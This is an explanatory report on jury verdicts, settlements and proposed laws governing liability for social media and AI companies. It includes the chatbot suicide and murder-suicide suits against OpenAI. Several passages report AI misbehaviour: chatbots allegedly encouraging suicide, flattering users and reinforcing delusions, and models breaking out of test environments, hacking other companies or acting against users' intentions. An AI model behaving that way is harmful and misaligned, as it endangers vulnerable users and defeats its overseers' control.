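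In June, Kuhl denied the companies' requests to undo the verdict, and both appealed in July. The appeals court may have to decide whether the distinction between design and content is valid. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, calls it illusory because arranging other people's posts is part of publishing.

Lawyers use bellwether verdicts to estimate what similar cases are worth, but one verdict is a small sample. Even if only three juries in ten would side with plaintiffs like Kaley, there would be a 30% chance that the first jury did. In August, a plaintiffs' lawyer asked to combine the next two Los Angeles trials, and Meta's lawyer called them "fundamentally different cases", according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*.

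### A different question in New Mexico

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe found against Meta in a suit by New Mexico's attorney general and imposed $375 million in civil penalties. The penalties were more than 60 times the Los Angeles award, but the two juries decided different questions.

New Mexico accused Meta of misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms, including the risk from sexual predators, and of exploiting children's inexperience. The state sued under a consumer protection law, so it did not have to show that Instagram had made any particular child ill. The law allows penalties of up to $5,000 per violation, and at the maximum, $375 million corresponds to 75,000 violations. The Santa Fe jurors mostly had to compare what Meta told the public with what it knew, while the Los Angeles jurors had to separate an app's effect on a girl from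 the effects of everything else in her life. Meta said it would appeal.

The two verdicts show that jurors in two states, working from different evidence, were willing to blame Meta for choices about its product. They are not independent proof that Instagram harms children's mental health, because only the Los Angeles jury decided whether it had harmed someone.

### The chatbot suits in San Francisco

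Lawyers in chatbot cases treat the social media trials as models, partly because both kinds of suit attribute the harm to design choices intended to keep people engaged and rely on a company's internal documents. The law firm Epstein Becker Green wrote that a jury had now applied "product liability logic to algorithmic design", although the Los Angeles verdict was formally for negligence. Some of the same lawyers also work on both sets of cases, including those at Matthew Bergman's Social Media Victims Law Center.

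The best-known chatbot suit came from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They say the chatbot became his confidant and encouraged him. In their complaint, filed that August, they call his death the "predictable result of deliberate design choices", as quoted in Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations* (2025).

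California's courts have since gathered such suits into one proceeding in San Francisco, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families. In July, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that lawyers expected the number of cases to rise from about two dozen to 50 or more. By December 1, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated cases before him, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026). No trial date appears to have been announced. Several state attorneys general have also sued OpenAI.

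Before any trial, the court has to decide whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI says it is a service. If the court agrees, the families could not use strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product however careful it was. They would have to prove negligence. National Law Review describes how courts have split on the same question about social media. One California judge called Facebook more like a service, while Gonzalez Rogers, in federal court, examined each disputed feature separately. The label may matter less to jurors than to lawyers, since jurors would hear about what OpenAI knew and what it could have changed under either theory.

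OpenAI may also argue that the First Amendment protects what its chatbot writes. The argument has some force, because a novel or song that someone blames for a suicide normally has strong constitutional protection. But a chatbot, unlike a novelist or songwriter, can reply to one troubled person for months. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, tried a similar defense when Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims proceed, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. She was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

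No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle on undisclosed terms with Garcia and with families in several other states. The families avoided the strain of a trial and the risk of losing, but the settlements prevented what might have been the first jury verdict on a chatbot.

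Cases in which someone other than the user died may be harder for OpenAI to defend. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, claiming that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions and directed them at her (Fortune, 2025). A federal judge has let a separate suit over the same deaths proceed alongside the state case, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Like the couple in Key Largo, Adams was not using the product that her estate blames. Jurors could assign most of the fault to her son and still make the companies pay damages.

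### Why a chatbot did what it did

A lawyer can explain Tesla's lockout rule in one sentence because engineers wrote it, but nobody writes a chatbot's replies in advance. A developer first trains a language model to predict text, then rewards the kinds of reply that people prefer. People often prefer to hear that they are right, so this training can make the model flatter users and agree with them, a tendency called sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model at issue in the San Francisco cases, because the update had made it too flattering. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

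Jurors could understand that story, but it would not explain any particular reply. An expert might rerun a conversation to see what the model writes, but replies vary from one run to the next, and the company may have changed the model since. Suppose a dangerous reply appears in 4 out of 100 attempts. The plaintiff's expert could call that a defect in something that hundreds of millions of people use, while the defense expert could cite the same test to say that the model behaved properly 96% of the time.

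Jurors will probably find internal records easier to follow. National Law Review predicts that plaintiffs will demand OpenAI's safety evaluations, its messages about product plans, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. If employees warned about long emotional conversations and managers released the model anyway, jurors could judge that decision without knowing how training works. As with the Tesla data, they may punish the company for a damaging email instead of deciding whether the design was unsafe.

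### What a safer chatbot would have done

The Raine complaint says OpenAI could have stopped dangerous conversations, sent the user to safety resources, or flagged messages for a person to review, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The complaint adds that the company already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material. That comparison would be powerful in front of a jury because it suggests that OpenAI chose to leave out the safeguard.

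OpenAI can answer that a request for song lyrics is easier to recognize than a person in danger. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations in a given week that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These rates are hypothetical but not pessimistic. For every million users, the detector would flag 1,425 people correctly and 9,985 by mistake, so only about one alert in eight would be right.

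Whether that is acceptable depends on what follows an alert. Showing thousands of people a crisis line number they don't need does very little harm. Calling the police to their homes or letting strangers read their messages could do real harm, and might teach people in distress to hide it. Ending the conversation could also leave someone alone at a bad moment. Under the risk-utility test, jurors have to weigh the effects on all of those users, but they will hear in detail only about the one who died.

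### Whether the replies caused the act

Chatbot cases have an advantage over most injury suits because the conversations survive. In one of the San Francisco cases, the father of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old, says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*. The complaint alleges that the chatbot raised dark philosophical ideas on its own, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself. Jurors can read such exchanges and judge their tone. But lawyers will choose the excerpts, and even a complete transcript can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

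In its answer to the Raine suit, OpenAI said that Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had pointed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had violated its terms by getting around its safeguards. His parents' lawyers reply that a product that kept discussing suicide after all those warnings was not working. Both arguments could be partly right, since someone already at serious risk might still have survived if the conversation had gone differently. The "substantial factor" test will therefore matter.

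Experts will have little research on general causation. Lonely or suicidal people may turn to chatbots more often, so a higher suicide rate among heavy users would not show that the chatbots were responsible. The formula for the share of injuries a product causes assumes that researchers have already adjusted for such differences. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which can break the causal link to a defendant's earlier conduct. There are exceptions, such as when the defendant had a special duty to protect the person, but judges have not settled how they apply to chatbot companies.

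A jury might also have to assign a share of the fault to the person who died. California doesn't bar recovery when that share is high, so if jurors assigned a user 67% of the fault, the same share McGee received, the family could still recover a third of its losses. Most other states do bar recovery at that level, and the family would get nothing.

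## What jury verdicts can and cannot do to govern AI

If a San Francisco jury orders OpenAI to pay a bereaved family, the money will go only to that family. Many supporters of such lawsuits also hope to make AI companies more careful with everyone else. Congress has not passed a law on the safety of the most capable AI models, so a lawsuit is one of the few ways to make a developer defend its decisions in public.

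### What the threat of damages achieves

Damages go to the people who were hurt, whereas a regulator's fine usually goes to the government. But compensation through the courts is slow. Tesla's appeal in *Benavides* still appeared undecided more than seven years after the crash.

The argument for deterrence is that a company will pay for a safeguard if it costs less than the damages it prevents. For each kind of accident, the company expects to pay

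expected liability = chance of harm × chance that the victim sues and wins × award

Suppose a flaw in a chatbot causes $10 million of harm a year, and a $6 million safeguard would prevent all of it. If only a quarter of the victims sue and win, the company expects to pay $2.5 million and has no financial reason to add the safeguard. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 1998 that punitive damages should make up the difference, which in this example would require courts to quadruple each award.

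The best evidence on whether liability deters carelessness comes from medicine, and it is mixed. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that preventable injuries in hospitals rose after several states capped malpractice damages. But most of the 37 studies that Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed in 2020 found no link between a higher risk of being sued and better care. Insurers pay most malpractice awards and rarely charge a careless doctor much more than a careful one, so a company that pays out of its own funds may respond more strongly than doctors do. There are too few verdicts against AI companies to test whether liability deters them.

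Insurance could help if insurers demanded precautions before they covered a developer. But companies have no reason to buy cover for harm to others unless they expect to be held liable for it, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. California has mostly relied on disclosure instead. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the state's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards, and dropped an earlier bill's focus on liability. The law limits penalties to $1 million per violation, while the Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million over one crash.

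### Documents that only a lawsuit uncovers

Lawsuits can also reveal what a company knew. In 2010 a Georgia nurse, Brooke Melton, died when her Chevrolet crashed. An engineer working for her parents' lawyer found that General Motors had replaced a faulty ignition switch with a better one in later cars without changing the part number. Federal safety regulators had twice decided not to open an investigation into the earlier cars. In 2014, General Motors recalled about 2.6 million cars over the faulty switch.

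The AI trials have produced similar material. Without *Musk v. Altman*, the public would probably never have read Greg Brockman's private journal, and without *Benavides*, people outside Tesla might never have seen what the car's cameras recorded.

But discovery doesn't make documents public by itself. Judges often let companies mark files as confidential, and a settlement can keep them out of court. General Motors settled with Melton's parents before the recall. Managers may also tell engineers to write fewer messages instead of fixing the problem, because a worried engineer's message can lose the company a case. Courts can discourage this, as in the *Epic* case, where the judge let the jury hold Google's deleted chats against it.

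### Meta's settlement with the states

The largest result of the social media litigation was a settlement reached before the jury gave a verdict. On August 18, 2026, Meta went before a federal jury in Oakland on claims that it had enticed young users and misled the public about the risks. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey brought the consumer protection claims, and 29 states sued under a children's privacy law, according to The Star's *What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026). Eight days later, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Judge Gonzalez Rogers signed the agreement the same day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*.

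Under the agreement, Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years. It will limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and block their access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limits. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) adds that an independent auditor will check compliance. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

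A jury could not have ordered these changes. The Los Angeles jury could only award Kaley money, and $6 million is trivial to Meta. But jury verdicts help determine how much a company will pay to settle. In New Mexico, which has about 2.1 million people, a jury imposed $375 million in penalties. At the same rate per resident, the 47 settling states would have collected roughly $50 billion. Meta guaranteed $12 billion, so by this crude estimate it would gain by settling if it put the chance of such losses above about 24%. Meta faced other pressures too. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), James Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media credited both the evidence at the trial and a bill pending in California.

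The settlement did not change infinite scroll, one of the features Kaley's lawyers had blamed. Suits by individuals and school districts continue. The auditor can report concerns to the states, but its recommendations do not bind Meta. Its reports will probably stay confidential, so parents will have trouble finding out whether the changes worked.

Critics of what they call regulation by litigation object to how such rules are made. The Meta agreement will affect how millions of teenagers use their phones, but no legislature voted on its terms. An agency writing the same rules would normally have to publish a draft and answer comments from the public, including Meta's competitors. Those competitors have particular reason to complain, because about $5 billion of the money depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap becoming bound by similar obligations, which gives the states a financial interest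 in imposing Meta's terms on them. If they do become bound, Meta's daily limit for teenagers also falls to one hour.

This objection is serious, though most state attorneys general are elected, and legislators had years to write their own rules and can still pass different ones. The objection is weaker against a single verdict, which applies an existing law to one company and binds no one else.

### Why punitive awards are hard to predict

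Meta had reason to fear a jury partly because punitive awards vary so much. In a 1998 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein gave 899 jury-eligible Texans short descriptions of cases in which a company had injured someone. Some rated, from 0 to 6, how outrageous the company's behavior was or how severely the company deserved to be punished. Others named a sum in punitive damages.

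People largely agreed on the ratings, even across income, sex and race, but the dollar amounts they chose varied widely. The researchers attributed this to the fact that a rating scale has fixed ends, while dollars have no upper limit and jurors get no examples to guide them. Two equally angry jurors might write down $100,000 and $10 million.

In an experiment, about 500 six-person mock juries usually awarded more after discussion than their typical member had wanted beforehand. In about a quarter of the juries, the award was at least as high as the most punitive member had initially wanted.

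Exxon paid for part of this research program after a jury ordered it to pay $5 billion in punitive damages over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), the Supreme Court declined to rely on the studies because Exxon had helped fund them. But it relied on other research to conclude that the real problem with punitive awards was their "stark unpredictability". It cut the award, by then $2.5 billion, to about $508 million.

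Critics also doubted that the experiments resembled trials. Neil Vidmar, who worked on the Arizona jury project, argued that they left out much of what guides real jurors. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues found that in nearly 9,000 real trials, judges and juries awarded punitive damages about equally often, and in similar proportion to compensatory damages. Joni Hersch and Kip Viscusi identified 63 punitive awards of at least $100 million and found that juries had made 95% of them. Both findings can be true if juries behave much like judges in ordinary cases but occasionally award much more. Plaintiffs with the largest claims may also prefer a jury, which would exaggerate the difference.

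For AI companies, the rare enormous awards matter most, because a company facing a single huge suit cannot plan around the average award as a company with hundreds of similar suits can. Kahneman and his colleagues sensibly suggested letting jurors rate how much punishment the conduct deserves and having someone else convert the rating into dollars.

### Making companies pay for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants to use punitive damages for another purpose, which is to give AI developers more reason to prevent catastrophes they couldn't pay for. As *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains, a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the developer before it had paid in full, and in the worst case nobody would be left to sue. No insurer could cover the loss either. Ordinary damages therefore give the developer too little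 reason to prevent such a disaster.

Weil's solution is to collect for that risk earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller injury in a way that could have been a catastrophe, the court would add

punitive damages = (chance of the catastrophe × its cost) ÷ chance of the smaller injury

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, for an expected cost of $10 million. If the same flaw has a 1% chance of causing a smaller injury first, the punitive damages for that injury should be $1 billion. Before release, the developer would then face a 1% chance of paying $1 billion, which is also an expected cost of $10 million, so it would have reason to spend up to that much on removing the flaw.

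But someone must estimate these probabilities. In *Musk v. Altman*, Gonzalez Rogers excluded Russell's borrowed estimates of extinction risk, so a plaintiff using Weil's theory would need an expert who could defend such numbers under Rule 702. Jurors would then have to convert the numbers into dollars, the task at which Kahneman's mock jurors were least reliable.

Existing law is also an obstacle to Weil's proposal. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, a requirement Weil would drop. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. If the smaller injury cost $50 million, a $1 billion punitive award would be 20 times the compensation. Weil can answer that the Court has sometimes compared punitive damages with the harm that could have happened.

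Weil also argues for strict liability, under which a developer must pay for harm from especially dangerous activities no matter how careful it was. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, published a model state bill along these lines, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would treat frontier AI as "an ultra-hazardous activity", give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury, and prevent companies from forcing them into arbitration.

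Opponents say strict liability would slow innovation. A second commentary from the Institute for Law & AI replies that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a model that does more good than harm should still be worth building. That holds only if the developer collects most of the benefit. A company that gives away a useful model would pay for all the accidents and earn little from the people it helped. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) lists damage to open-source AI among the drawbacks, along with the risk that developers might start competing with their own customers, presumably because they could control the risk better by selling finished services themselves.

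### The questions that juries never reach

Fewer than one in a hundred federal civil cases reaches a jury. In 2025 xAI, Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of hiring its engineers and encouraging them to bring confidential information with them. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint before trial in February 2026 but let xAI refile. On June 15 she dismissed it for good because xAI had described at most the passive receipt of information, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reported that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its secrets. In July xAI gave notice of an appeal, and OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal fees.

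The dismissal spared OpenAI an expensive trial based on speculation. It also means no jury will examine how AI companies use what new employees know, unless an appeals court revives the case. The question will come up again, since Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets in the same month.

A jury's verdict binds only the parties and sets no precedent. A court may stop a company from contesting a point it lost in an earlier case, but only if the jury clearly decided that point, which is hard to show from a brief verdict form. A jury may also answer a much narrower question than the one the public cares about. The Oakland jurors decided when Musk should have sued, and left open whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

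Above all, a damages suit can only follow an injury. That is tolerable for a faulty safeguard in a car, where early crashes can lead to a better design, but it makes lawsuits a poor way to learn about a danger that might kill thousands of people the first time.

### Nine states against OpenAI

State attorneys general can avoid part of this problem because they can often sue over a misleading statement without proving that it injured anyone. On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In its 83-page complaint, the state alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that has contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and it seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*).

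On October 14, less than two months after the Meta settlement, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits. Bernard and Hendrix reported that the suits share lawyers and long passages of text. The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and others that its products were safe when it had reason to know they weren't. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and of using flattery and imitations of human emotion to make users dependent.

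Like the New Mexico case against Meta, these suits are mainly about honesty, which a jury should be better able to judge than whether a chatbot caused one person's death. But they also involve frontier AI safety, including the danger that AI agents will commit computer crimes against their users' intentions, and Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Jurors could decide whether OpenAI described its testing honestly, but they would find it much harder to decide how much testing is enough.

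Courts in nine states could each give a different answer, and OpenAI might have to satisfy the strictest one. It would then face pressure to settle like the pressure on Meta. Some of these disputes may not go to jurors, because the Seventh Amendment does not bind state courts. California's Supreme Court, for example, held in 2020 that the state can seek penalties for false advertising without a jury.

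### Agency fines after *Jarkesy*

Federal agencies have less freedom to impose fines without a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a defendant whom the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined for fraud after a hearing inside the agency had a right to a jury. The Court reasoned that civil penalties are a common-law type of remedy because they punish people rather than restore what a victim lost, and that securities fraud is closely related to an old common-law claim. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling could threaten more than 200 statutes.

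The Court limited the damage two years later. The Federal Communications Commission had fined four phone companies a total of nearly $200 million over their handling of customers' location data, and on June 4, 2026, the Court upheld the procedure by eight votes to one. Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Court did so because the agency's order doesn't bind the company. If the company refuses to pay, the Justice Department must sue it and prove the case to a jury from the beginning. Until the government wins, no interest builds up and the agency can't hold the unpaid fine against the company.

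If Congress creates an AI regulator, it could copy this arrangement. The agency's specialists would investigate and propose a penalty, and a jury would hear the case only if the company refused to pay. This would leave juries with the hardest cases. The Justice Department might also decline to sue, in which case its lawyers, not the regulator's, would have the final say.

The right to a jury would matter much less for an order to stop releasing a model. Courts of equity traditionally issued such orders without juries, and *Jarkesy* concerned civil penalties. An AI regulator could therefore have strong powers before an accident and still need a jury to collect a large fine after one.

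### Bills that would change what jurors decide

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would combine a regulator with lawsuits. The government would set safety standards and test models inside the companies, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The outline also provides for civil penalties and lets states adopt stronger rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could halt dangerous models almost immediately.

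If the draft removes the need to prove carelessness, trials would be simpler because jurors would not have to decide whether a developer had trained its model with reasonable care. They would still have to decide whether the model's action caused the loss and whether that action was unintended. A company could argue that the user had wanted the AI to do what it did. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, people blamed users much more when that was the case.

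Another proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would classify AI systems as products, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. That would settle whether a chatbot is a product but leave jurors with the difficult question of whether its design was defective. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would require AI developers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

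Some bills would reduce the jury's role. The 2025 RISE Act offered developers protection from lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained and specified their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would shield a developer from liability for the worst harms if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report, unless it acted intentionally or recklessly. A developer that published both documents could therefore avoid paying for a catastrophe caused by its own carelessness.

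Trials may also influence legislators by showing them gaps in existing law, but there is little sign that jury verdicts prompted the frontier AI bills. Jacobs justified hers by saying that companies' models had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate to demand binding standards and independent audits, also citing the summer's incidents and whistleblowers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that the senators from both parties who called for civil and criminal liability later that month were worried about rogue AI agents. The link between trials and lawmaking looks stronger for children's online safety, where the Meta case and a California bill were moving forward at the same time.

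### Judges, specialists, arbitrators and regulators

A trial before a judge may also leave the main question unanswered. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency sued in London over the training of an image generator. During the trial in 2025, Getty dropped its central claim because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith then rejected most of the remaining claims, finding only limited trademark infringement in images that reproduced Getty's watermarks.

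The judge in Getty's case explained her reasons at length. She held that the model was not an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's photographs, and she later allowed Getty to appeal on that point. Other companies can read the ruling and plan around it, whereas an American jury might have reached the same result by writing "no" on a form, without giving reasons.

Specialist tribunals could handle repeated questions of causation. In 1986, after lawsuits had driven several vaccine makers out of the market, Congress created a compensation program in which specialist officials called special masters decide claims without a jury. Claimants don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. When thousands of families claimed that vaccines cause autism, the special masters examined the theory in a few test cases and rejected it in detailed opinions in 2009. A similar program for chatbot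 injuries could spare families years of litigation, but it would need a list of recognized injuries, and researchers don't yet know enough about chatbots to write one.

Arbitration is faster than a jury trial and can use an expert arbitrator, but it suits the parties better than the public. Hearings are normally private and awards create no precedent, so a user can be compensated while the public learns almost nothing about the product. Arbitration also can't bind a bystander who never accepted the company's terms. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the AI LEAD Act would bar enforcement of contract terms that restrict where or how people can sue over AI.

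A regulator's main advantage is that it can act before anyone is hurt. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works well when companies know more about their risks than the government does. He thought regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, or when victims would have trouble tracing the harm to it. AI companies do know more about their models than any agency, but a large enough disaster would bankrupt them, so the case for a regulator is stronger for catastrophic risks than for ordinary injuries.

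An expert agency also needs reliable tests, and many do not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework for relying on severe-risk evaluations and outside audits that require methods nobody has developed. Regulators assessing a new model may therefore have to choose between disputed expert opinions, much as jurors do, although regulators can hire more experts and change their minds later.

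The European Union began by regulating AI through its AI Act, but it withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, leaving a gap there. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability rules after recent incidents with AI agents, some during testing, before the systems were on sale.
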